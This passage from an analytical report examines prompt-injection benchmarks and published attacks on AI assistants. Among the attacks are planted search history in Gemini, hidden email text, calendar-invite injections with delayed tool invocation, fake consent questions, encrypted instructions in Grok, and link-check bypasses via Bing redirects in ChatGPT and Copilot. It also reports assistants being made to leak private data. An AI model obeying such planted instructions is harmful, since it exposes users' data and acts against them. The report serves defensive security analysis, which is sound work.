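1 − (1 − p)^k

If each attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, the attacker would have a 54% chance of succeeding at least once within four attempts, 79% within eight and 98% within twenty. The measured rate was only 78.6% after 200 attempts.

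The most likely explanation is that the scenarios differ greatly. Anthropic's graphical test for Opus 5 had 14 scenarios. The 78.6% rate matches 11 out of 14, and the 57.1% rate with safeguards matches 8 out of 14. If the earlier test was the same size, the attacker broke 11 scenarios at least once and never broke the other three.

In that case the formula has to be applied to each scenario separately and the results averaged:

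S(k) = (1/14) × Σ [1 − (1 − pᵢ)^k]

Here pᵢ is the chance of success in scenario i. If pᵢ is zero in three of the 14 scenarios, S(k) cannot exceed 11/14, however many attempts the attacker makes. More generally, when some scenarios are easier than others, S(k) for repeated attempts is always lower than the simple formula gives with the average p.

The two published figures don't show how the weakness was spread among the other 11 scenarios. Attempts might have succeeded about 23% of the time in each, which would point to a general problem. Or they might have succeeded almost every time in two scenarios and about 5% of the time in the other nine, in which case fixing those two would remove most of the successful attempts. A scenario that survived 200 attempts may also be unsafe, because if one attempt in 300 works, there is about an even chance that all 200 will fail.

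The same pattern appears in other tests. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that, in an earlier Gray Swan benchmark, attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt and 63% with 100. The table compares several reported results with the simple formula's predictions.

| Test | One attempt | Attempts allowed | Predicted by the simple formula | Reported |
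|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, graphical interface | 17.8% | 200 | Over 99.9% | 78.6% |
| Opus 4.5, earlier Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, newer Gray Swan benchmark | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20.0% |
| Opus 5, browser without safeguards | 3.7% | 10 | 31% | 8.5% |
| Opus 5, newer Gray Swan benchmark | 0.2% | 15 | 3% | 2.0% |

In every row the reported figure is lower, which means that successes cluster. The clearest example is the browser result for Opus 5, where all the successful attempts came from 11 of the 129 scenarios. Within those 11, the attack worked more than 40% of the time.

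An average success rate can understate the risk from a planted web page. Suppose an attacker writes 100 pages with an average success rate of 0.2%. Each page might fool the model once in 500 readings, or 99 might never work while the last works 20% of the time. In the second case, an attacker who can test the pages will publish only the one that works, and everyone whose question brings up that page will face a 20% risk.

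Anthropic argues that its adaptive tests deliberately favour the attacker, because real attackers usually can't practise on the exact system they want to hijack, and repeated attempts make them more likely to be noticed. This is a fair point about an agent working inside a company, but it is weaker for AI search, where anyone can publish a page, ask the public product a question and see whether the answer changed. The researcher who attacked YouTube's Ask Studio did much the same with a comment, and needed only a few attempts to get the wording right.

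### OpenAI's automated attacker

OpenAI also found that the usual tests had become too easy for its models. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026), published in July, describes a model trained to attack the company's other models. GPT-Red writes an injection, sees how the target responds and tries again. During training, it is rewarded for causing a real failure, while the defending models are rewarded for resisting the attack and still finishing their original task. Both sides keep improving, so the attacks that the defenders face keep changing.

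Help Net Security's *GPT-Red beat human red teamers on a prompt injection test* (2026) reports that GPT-Red, an automated attacker, succeeded in 84% of the scenarios in one test against GPT-5.1, an older model. OpenAI had kept those scenarios out of GPT-Red's training. Human red-teamers succeeded in only a small share of them. If automated attackers are now better than people at prompt injection, older results based on human attackers may also overstate how well the defences work.

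GPT-Red also succeeded against a real system, a vending machine in OpenAI's office run by an AI agent that Andon Labs built. After practising in a simulation, GPT-Red got the live agent to cut the price of one item to $0.50, list an expensive new item at the same price and cancel another customer's order. An attacker can therefore get useful practice from a simulation, even without access to the real target.

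OpenAI trains its released models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, on GPT-Red's attacks. An early GPT-Red attack called "Fake Chain-of-Thought" fooled GPT-5.1 more than 95% of the time, but works less than 10% of the time against Sol. Judging by its name, it is similar to the imitation reasoning that worked well for Ye and colleagues. Only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections succeed against Sol, and OpenAI found no drop in the model's general ability or increase in wrongful refusals.

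The 0.05% figure is less useful for judging AI search because Sol had already trained against GPT-Red's attacks. The figure also covers only direct injection, while the main risk to a search assistant comes from web pages. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports more relevant numbers from an August update to the GPT-5.6 system card. When the instruction was in material that an agent read, an average of 3.77% of attempts succeeded against Sol, about 75 times the rate for direct attacks.

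The other two versions of GPT-5.6 did slightly better than Sol in OpenAI's indirect tests, at 3.32% for Terra and 2.94% for Luna. Gray Swan's benchmark ranked the three in the opposite order, with Luna more than twice as likely as Sol to be successfully attacked within 15 attempts. The order probably reversed because the tests use different attacks, and models differ in which attacks work on them. The tests also count success differently, but that alone doesn't easily explain a complete reversal. A small difference between two models on one benchmark therefore isn't a good reason to prefer one of them.

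### What each company publishes

Anthropic's published results are the easiest to examine. The Opus 5 card has seven pages on prompt injection and gives results per attempt and per scenario, with and without safeguards. It also includes unfavourable results, such as Mythos 5's 29.7% in the browser.

Even so, the browser results leave out the setting that many users probably have. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's assistant for office work, always runs with probes, and auto mode is optional. Anthropic tested Cowork with no safeguards, which no customer gets, and with auto mode, but gave no browser result for probes alone. The results also omit how often auto mode blocks something harmless, so a reader can't tell how much it disrupted legitimate work to reach 0%.

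OpenAI publishes average rates for direct and indirect attacks across its test environments. TechRepublic notes that these rates are shares of test attempts, not the chance of a breach in a real product. According to its contents page, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers prompt injection in about two pages, right after jailbreaks.

Google's documents for Gemini 4 Argon are the longest, with a 14-page model card and a 217-page report on safety and security. thezvi described Argon's resistance to prompt injection as "world class" but found the report frustrating because it often gave scores without enough information to interpret them. Google also switched between two older Gemini models in its comparisons, so that Argon always came out ahead. For red-team tests, the model card reports only that the results met Google's launch thresholds. This is hard to interpret without knowing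 the thresholds, so Gray Swan's independent figure is more useful.

All these scores go out of date quickly. Anthropic published the Opus 5 card on 24 July and the one for its successor less than two months later. OpenAI published its GPT-6 Astra card on 3 September and its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on 17 November. A product may switch models several times a year, so an old score may describe a model the product no longer uses.

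### Search summaries and video

None of these company tests measures whether a planted instruction can slant a search summary or an answer about a video. Gray Swan's scenarios end in an irreversible action, such as a payment or a leak. Anthropic's adaptive tests cover coding, computer use and browsing. OpenAI's indirect tests include web pages among the content an agent reads, but the published rates don't separate distorted answers from harmful actions.

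One reason may be that actions are easier to check than answers. A program can tell whether an agent sent an email to the wrong address. It is harder to tell whether a summary praised a hotel because of an injected instruction or because the hotel has good reviews. A fair test would have to run the same question many times with and without the planted text and compare the answers. It would also have to let the attacker revise the text, and it would have to include the retrieval step, because a page that never reaches the model can't influence it.

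The closest published evidence comes from tests that used fixed attacks, such as those by Khodayari and colleagues on summaries of real web pages and by Lu and colleagues on video. Neither shows how well AI Mode or Ask YouTube would resist an attacker who kept adapting.

Agent scores are still somewhat informative. A model that ignores an order to send out a password has probably learned, to some extent, not to take orders from web pages in general. But many of the attacks in agent tests ask for something obviously harmful, so a model could score very well on Gray Swan's benchmark and still follow an instruction to mention a particular electric bicycle first.

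### Has browser injection been solved?

The Decoder based its headline, *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, on the 0% result across 129 scenarios, but explains in the article that the rate was zero only with auto mode on. OpenAI doubts that prompt injection will ever be fully solved. David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre also doubts it, because of how language models work.

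These positions conflict less than they seem to, because successful attacks can become very rare without becoming impossible. The Decoder's claim is about how often attacks work on one product, while the sceptics' is about whether anyone can guarantee that they won't. The sceptics' argument about how models work doesn't imply that success rates must stay high. Without safeguards, the success rate in the browser fell from 31.5% with Opus 4.8 to 3.7% with Opus 5, so anyone who expected the models themselves to make little progress has been wrong so far.

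But the evidence is too weak to call the problem solved. Anthropic tested 129 scenarios with ten attempts at each, or about 1,290 attempts per configuration. When none of n independent trials fails, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n, with 95% confidence. That limit is 0.23% if every attempt counts as a separate trial. Because successes cluster by scenario, it is safer to count the 129 scenarios, which raises the limit to 2.3% of scenarios like these. Ten attempts per scenario is also far fewer than the 200 that Shade gets in the other tests.

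Perfect or near-perfect scores also call for caution because they have sometimes meant that the test needed replacing. Anthropic stopped reporting results on an older Gray Swan benchmark because Claude models had scored at or near the maximum for several releases. Many attacks then succeeded on the replacement benchmark and the new browser test, including almost a third of the browser attempts against Opus 4.8.

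The 0% result also depends partly on auto mode's classifier, which blocks dangerous actions. When an assistant only writes a summary, there is no such action to block, so protection depends on the model and any checks on incoming text. Anthropic hasn't published a browser result for that combination.

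## How have the defences held up in released products?

Since early 2025, outside researchers have bypassed every main kind of safeguard in released AI assistants, including classifiers, link checks, isolated models and user confirmation. Most of the flaws they published would have let a stranger use text to make the assistant send out private data, and providers usually fixed them within a few months. These were demonstrations, and none of the reports discussed below identifies a real user who lost anything.

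### Search in Gemini and ChatGPT

Tenable's *The Trifecta* (2025) describes three flaws in Gemini that the security company found and Google fixed before the report came out in September. One affected search personalisation, in which Gemini uses a person's past Google searches to tailor its answers. A malicious website could make a visitor's browser start a Google search containing instructions, then cancel it after Google had logged the search but before the page changed. When Gemini later read the user's search history, it followed the instructions and added a link to its reply. The link's web address contained the user's saved information and location, which the attacker received if the user clicked it.

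Tenable's attack worked because Gemini couldn't distinguish searches the user had typed from ones a website had planted. Gemini ignored searches that were too long, so Tenable split the instructions across several. Planting many copies of these in the search history made the attack more reliable on accounts with a lot of genuine searches. Google rolled back the vulnerable model.

The second flaw bypassed defences that otherwise worked. Gemini no longer loaded images from outside sites, it sent links through a google.com address, and it sometimes refused to answer when it detected an injection. But most of these defences control what appears on the user's screen, and Gemini's browsing tool fetches pages without displaying anything, so it could send out private data in a page's address. Gemini refused a plain request to do this but complied when Tenable imitated the format Gemini uses to call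 the tool, which the "Show thinking" panel had revealed. Tenable tested this step with its own prompt, so a real attacker would also have needed a way to get the prompt into Gemini, such as the planted searches. Google says it now prevents this kind of leak in indirect injections.

The third flaw affected people who run software on Google Cloud and use Gemini to summarise their server logs. Anyone who can contact a public server can put text in its logs, and Tenable used this to get a phishing link into Gemini's summary. Google stopped displaying clickable links in those summaries.

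In November 2025, Tenable's *HackedGPT* reported seven flaws and techniques affecting ChatGPT. OpenAI had isolated the riskiest step, reading web pages, in a separate model called SearchGPT, which had no access to the user's memories or conversation. SearchGPT resembles the quarantined model in Willison's two-model design. It was very easy to hijack, but in theory an attacker who did so would find no user data to steal.

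Tenable got instructions to SearchGPT in two ways. In the first, it put them in a comment under a blog post that the user asked ChatGPT to summarise. In the second, the user only had to ask an ordinary question. Tenable had built websites on obscure subjects, waited for the search system to index them, and shown the instructions only to SearchGPT.

The isolation failed because ChatGPT trusted SearchGPT's output. The planted text made SearchGPT end its answer with further instructions, which became part of the conversation. When the user sent the next message, ChatGPT treated them as its own earlier output and followed them. Tenable used a display bug to hide this part of the answer from the user. The instructions could also make ChatGPT save a memory that continued the leak in later conversations.

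The data still had to get past OpenAI's link check, which removed suspicious addresses from answers. The check always accepted bing.com, and Bing's search results use bing.com addresses that redirect to the listed site. Tenable couldn't alter those addresses to carry data, so it had Bing index one page for each letter of the alphabet and leaked words one letter at a time. This method worked against a released product, and OpenAI's later link rules still allow it in principle.

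OpenAI fixed some of the seven vulnerabilities that Tenable reported, but Tenable doesn't give dates for the fixes. Tenable developed the attacks mostly on GPT-4o and says several still worked on GPT-5 when it published its findings.

### Email summaries and calendar invitations

Gemini's email summaries had a simpler weakness. *Phishing For Gemini* (Figueroa, 2025) describes an attack that a researcher submitted to 0DIN, a programme that collects reports of AI flaws. The attacker sends an email containing an instruction in invisible text that is worded as if it came from an administrator. When the recipient clicks "Summarize this email", Gemini adds a warning that their Gmail password has been stolen and gives a phone number to call.

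Google had published defences after similar reports in 2024, but the technique still worked in July 2025. The defences were weak against hidden text, and Google's link checks didn't help because the fake warning used a phone number instead of a link. Figueroa recommends removing invisible text before the model reads the email and scanning summaries for phone numbers and urgent security language. The post doesn't include a response from Google to this submission.

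Attacks through calendar invitations had more serious effects. In *Invitation Is All You Need* (2025), Nassi, Cohen and Yair demonstrated 14 attacks on Gemini's web and mobile apps and on Google Assistant, using instructions placed in the titles of invitations, emails and shared documents. A user only had to ask about their schedule for Gemini to read the planted title. The researchers then made the assistant delete calendar events, open the windows in a smart home, start a Zoom video stream and leak email subject lines.

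Google already had a safeguard that stopped planted text from immediately activating an unrelated tool. To get around it, the planted instruction had Gemini wait until the user typed something harmless, such as "thanks", so that the action appeared to follow from the user's own message. Embrace The Red's *Google Gemini* describes this trick, called delayed tool invocation, which Johann Rehberger had found while testing Bard.

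Google responded with more user confirmations, better detection of suspicious links and classifiers for planted instructions. It reran the original attacks and many variations before the researchers published. Its statement called the scenarios "theoretical", although the researchers had carried out the attacks on released products and Google treated the repair as a high priority. Nassi and colleagues rated 73% of the threats they analysed as high or critical, and thought the new defences could reduce the risk to between very low and medium.

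### A "yes" to the wrong question

SafeBreach, the security company where Yair works, soon got past the new defences. SafeBreach's *Gemini's Secret Affair* (2026) describes instructions sent in ordinary WhatsApp, Slack or SMS messages. Gemini's voice assistant reads these messages when the user asks to hear their notifications.

The earlier attack, which waited for the user to say "thanks", now failed every time. But if Gemini asked whether to open the window and the user said yes, the window opened. SafeBreach inferred that Google's new check compared the user's reply with Gemini's last question, so the new attack made Gemini ask for permission in a way the user wouldn't understand. In one version, Gemini asked in Chinese whether to open the window, then asked in English whether that was all the user needed. An English speaker who thought the Chinese was a glitch would say yes to the second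 question, and Gemini would treat that yes as an answer to the first.

Another version used a link instead of a foreign language. The voice assistant doesn't read link text aloud, so Gemini displayed the question about the window as a link and asked aloud whether the user was still there. Someone driving would hear only the harmless question.

Both versions bypassed user confirmation and gave access to features that the calendar attacks couldn't reach. SafeBreach made Gemini save a false name for the user in its long-term memory and schedule a task to read out the user's recent messages every evening. Gemini could also attribute an attacker's message to one of the user's real contacts, taking the name from another notification.

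A second safeguard failed in the Zoom demonstration. Gemini refused to open addresses that Safe Browsing didn't recognise as safe, but it accepted a site with a clean history and followed that site's redirect into a Zoom meeting. SafeBreach simulated the redirect on its test phone and did not change the real website.

Google told SafeBreach that improvements to its content classifier had stopped the attacks. A more direct way to address the mistaken consent would be to read the pending action aloud, in the user's language, just before accepting a "yes". SafeBreach doesn't report whether Google did this.

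### Encrypted instructions in Grok

In August 2026, Adversa AI's *Zero-click Grok data theft* described an attack on xAI's chatbot, Grok, that hid an instruction from filters by encrypting it. The user asks Grok to summarise a web page that contains a block of encrypted text, the key, and a request to decrypt it. A classifier can read all of this, but it can't recover the instruction because classifiers don't run decryption programs. Grok can run programs, so it decrypts the text.

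The instruction then reached Grok as the output of code it had just run. According to Adversa AI, the model treats such output as more trustworthy than text from a web page. The decrypted instruction was to create another "key", which actually consisted of the user's name, approximate location, subscription level and all their prompts in the conversation. Grok put this data into a web address and opened the address without showing a warning or asking for confirmation.

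Encryption defeated only the first layer of defence. Checking the program's output before the model acted on it would have exposed the instruction in plain text, and a strict rule on outgoing addresses could have stopped the leak even if every classifier had failed. Adversa AI recommends holding back actions whose details come from web pages or decrypted text, which is close to how CaMeL's tags work. The company has an interest in this advice because it sells security tools for AI agents, but the advice fits the failure it demonstrated.

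xAI acknowledged the report in June but gave no timetable, and it didn't answer two further messages. The attack still worked on 19 August. This wasn't the first time xAI had seemed unconcerned. Willison, in *Security ProbLLMs in xAI's Grok*, quotes a researcher whose earlier reports of injection and data leaks xAI had closed as "Informational".

The same method worked on Gemini, but that was a jailbreak because Adversa AI typed the encrypted text itself to get forbidden content. The attack succeeded much less often by August. Adversa AI couldn't determine whether Google had changed its filters, its model or both.

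### Cases from autumn 2026

The most detailed recent case involves Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant for Microsoft's office software. It follows an earlier attack called EchoLeak, in which Copilot obeyed instructions in an email when the user asked it something. *EchoLeak* (2025) traces how the attack got past Microsoft's injection classifier, its removal of links and its restriction on outside images. The attack got past the image restriction by using an allowed Microsoft Teams address.

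On 3 December 2026, members of the same team, now at Cato AI Labs, published three more leaks under the name ReLeak. Infosecurity Magazine's *Three Zero-Click Vulnerabilities Discovered in Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026) reports that the researchers used AI agents to write and test the malicious emails. Copilot rejected a direct instruction but followed one worded as a routine business requirement, according to TechRadar's *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot* (2026). Chang and colleagues had similar success with a fake survey.

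Once Copilot was following the email, the team had three ways to get data out:

- Copilot put the data in the address of an image, and Microsoft's search engine, Bing, fetched the image from the attacker's server.
- Copilot saved a document containing such an address, and a Microsoft service that inspects stored files opened it. Punto Informatico's *ReLeak* notes that this could happen after the chat had ended.
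- Copilot ran code that changed its own network settings and connected directly to the internet, although Microsoft's documentation said the isolated environment blocked outgoing traffic.

Microsoft patched all three. Cato still concluded that "too little progress has been made" since EchoLeak.

In September, Check Point Research reported a flaw in how OpenAI isolates ChatGPT users' sessions. ChatGPT runs code in containers, separate environments that can't contact those of other users. But every container could reach the same internal store of software packages and attach notes to the items in it. TechRadar's *A worrying ChatGPT bug let strangers read Gmail messages* explains that an attacker could leave instructions in the store and collect stolen data from it. The victim first had to open a shared conversation or use a prompt that told ChatGPT to check the store. In the demonstration,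 ChatGPT copied email data from a connected Gmail account to the attacker's session while answering the victim's question normally. OpenAI shut down the shared store.

Manus, an AI agent that can connect to Gmail, warned users when it found instructions in an email, but in a case from October the warning came too late. TechRadar's *This popular AI agent could be hacked by a single email* reports that Salt Labs disguised harmless code in an email with an unusual way of writing JavaScript. Manus decoded the email and ran the code before warning the user. Manus's developer has since patched the flaw.

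### What counts as a security bug

Google judges a prompt injection mainly by its effect on the victim. Google's (2023) criteria for AI reports included injections that the victim can't see and that change the victim's account or belongings. They also included injections into tools whose output is used in decisions that directly affect victims. They excluded misleading or forbidden content that people produce in their own session.

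Google started a separate reward programme for AI flaws in October 2025. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* reports that prompt injections, jailbreaks and alignment issues are out of scope, while attacks that change a victim's data or leak sensitive information without approval are in scope. Most of the attacks in this section fit both descriptions. Google probably pays for prompt injections that have serious consequences, but not for showing only that a model obeys planted text. Its own examples of qualifying bugs, cited in OODA Loop's *Google’s AI bounty program pays bug hunters up to $30K*, include an indirect injection that makes Google Home unlock a door.

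Google's bug bounty programme puts AI features in Search in its highest tier. A report of an attack that changes a victim's account or data can earn $20,000, and a report of one that leaks sensitive data can earn $15,000. An injection that only slants an AI Overview doesn't seem to qualify for either reward. Google asks people to report bad content through the feedback tools in each product.

The programme's phishing category also covers only HTML code that persists on a Google-branded site, reaches other users and appears without a warning about user-generated content. A fake notice in an AI summary can be just as convincing without meeting those conditions.

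The disagreement is clearest over invisible characters. Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character, includes "tag" characters that people normally can't see but a model can read. An attacker can write a whole instruction in them, a method known as ASCII smuggling. Tom's Guide's *Researcher finds security flaw in Gemini* reports that a researcher used it to give Gemini false information. In a calendar invitation, the invisible text could replace the organiser's details or add a hidden link. Google classed the attack as social engineering and said it had no plans to fix it.

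Google has a reasonable general argument for not treating every false statement its tools repeat as a security bug. Its *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* distinguish a vulnerability, which has a loophole that needs fixing, from an "abuse risk", which often comes with a useful feature. A tool that summarises strangers' messages will sometimes repeat false information from them. Classing each case as a security bug would produce a very long list of bugs, few of which a programmer could fix. The victim also usually has to act on the false information before any harm occurs. A flaw outside the reward programme can still get attention, since Google builds classifiers against planted instructions whether or not it pays for reports of them.

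This argument is much weaker for invisible characters, because people can't examine text that their screen doesn't show. Removing the characters would do little harm, because they have few legitimate uses apart from some flag emojis. In the same tests, Claude, ChatGPT and Microsoft Copilot resisted the attack because they cleaned their input in some way, while Grok and DeepSeek were vulnerable, as Gemini was.

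Google's own fixes also weaken its case. Tenable's attack on log summaries required the victim to believe a phishing message and click a link, and Google still changed the product. But Google refused to treat a fake notice in Ask Studio as a bug, although that attack also worked by putting a stranger's link in a Google summary. Google may see a difference in who was at risk or how likely an attack was, but it hasn't explained one publicly. Its position would be easier to defend if it used "social engineering" only for cases where the victim can see who a message comes from.

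Other companies have no settled standard either. Microsoft marked SearchLeak, a 2026 flaw in Copilot's enterprise search, as critical. Yet it scored the flaw 6.5 out of 10 for severity, while the US vulnerability database gave it 7.5, according to The Hacker News' *One-Click Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Could Have Let Attackers Steal Emails* (2026). Google acknowledged in *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* that the industry hadn't yet had a chance to develop norms for such bugs.

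### One route or one variant?

Most fixes with published dates took between one and five months.

| Flaw | Reported | Fixed | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini, calendar invitations | 22 February 2025 | Before the researchers published | Google asked for 90 days |
| Gemini, false consent | 17 August 2025 | By 14 November 2025 | Up to 89 days |
| Copilot, Reprompt | August 2025 | January 2026 | About 5 months |
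| Grok, encrypted instructions | 3 June 2026 | Still open on 19 August 2026 | More than 11 weeks |
| Copilot, ReLeak through code | Between 29 July and 20 August 2026 | 17 September 2026 | 4 to 7 weeks |
| Copilot, ReLeak through documents and images | Between 29 July and 20 August 2026 | 11 and 15 November 2026 | 12 to 16 weeks |

The fixes that lasted longest in this small sample removed something the attacker needed. For example, once AI Studio started displaying image tags as plain text, an injection could not make that page load an image, however it was worded. OpenAI's removal of the shared package store should block that route just as permanently. But each fix of this kind blocks only one way to send data out. Google's earlier limits on images and links were working when Tenable found that the browsing tool could also be used to send data out.

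Fixes that depend on recognising an attack have had to be repeated. Google blocked delayed actions after the calendar research, SafeBreach got them working again with a fake question, and Google then updated its classifier. Microsoft's classifier missed EchoLeak in 2025 and ReLeak in 2026. *Grok exfiltrates user data when malicious instructions are encrypted* likens guardrails in AI products to a barrier put up beside a dangerous bend in a road when engineers should have rebuilt the bend.

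Link checks also failed repeatedly because they approved a trusted domain without controlling where the request finally went. HackedGPT used Bing's redirects, EchoLeak used Teams, ReLeak used Bing's image fetching, and SafeBreach used a redirect from a site with a clean history. Large providers are particularly exposed because they run many services that fetch pages for one another, and an attacker can use an exception made for one of them to send data out.

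Links that open an assistant with a prompt already filled in have also caused several security problems. Tenable found that ChatGPT submitted such prompts automatically. In January 2026, Microsoft patched against Reprompt, an attack that used the same kind of link to steal data from the consumer version of Copilot. iTnews' *Microsoft patches single-click Copilot data stealing attack* explains that the attacker's server sent further instructions after the first prompt, so a security tool that checked only the link would have missed them.

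Five months later, Varonis, the security company that had found Reprompt, published SearchLeak. The Next Web reports that this attack used the same one-click technique and worked despite the enterprise product's stronger safeguards. *SearchLeak* (Taler, 2026) lists emails, meeting details and login codes among the data the attack could steal. A third Varonis attack on Copilot, CoSnitch, followed in August. It combined malicious links with false memories, according to TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions*. Microsoft patched each flaw, but malicious links remained a usable way to attack Copilot.

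### Demonstrations and victims

A successful demonstration proves that an attack was possible on a real product, which a benchmark can't do, but it doesn't show that criminals used the attack. iTnews found no reports of anyone exploiting Reprompt, and Cato knew of no customers affected by ReLeak. News coverage and databases can make a demonstration look like criminal use. OECD's *Grok AI Vulnerability Enables Encrypted Data Exfiltration Attack* (2026), an entry in an automated monitor of AI incidents, describes Grok's use as "directly linked to harm" and mentions stolen passwords. Adversa AI had reported a proof of concept and didn't list passwords among the leaked data.

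The lack of known victims is only moderately reassuring. Several of these attacks required no click and left nothing suspicious on the screen, so a victim would have had little reason to complain. Providers could search their logs for similar requests, but they don't say in their published responses whether they did. Attacks also occur outside the laboratory. Attackers used the fake Python library to ask agents for cryptocurrency, though nobody has confirmed that a real user's agent paid.

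The published cases are also a poor basis for comparing products. Researchers publish the attacks that worked and rarely say how many failed, so the cases don't show how often attacks succeed. Many of the researchers work for companies that sell security products, so they have a reason to choose well-known targets and dramatic effects, such as opening a stranger's windows. A product may also have more published flaws because more people tested it.

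Much of the testing stays private. Google's *VRP 2025 Year in Review* says a single AI hacking event in Tokyo in April 2025 produced more than 70 reports and over $400,000 in rewards, but it doesn't describe the flaws. If most were serious, the public cases understate both how often Google's defences fail and how many flaws Google fixes before they become public.

Reward rules affect which flaws researchers report. Adversa AI did not report its Gemini jailbreak to Google because jailbreaks were out of scope. A researcher who makes an AI Overview favour one hotel, or gets a false claim into an answer about a video, is less likely to earn a reward than one who steals an email. The small number of published injections against AI Overviews and Ask YouTube is therefore weak evidence that those products resist them.
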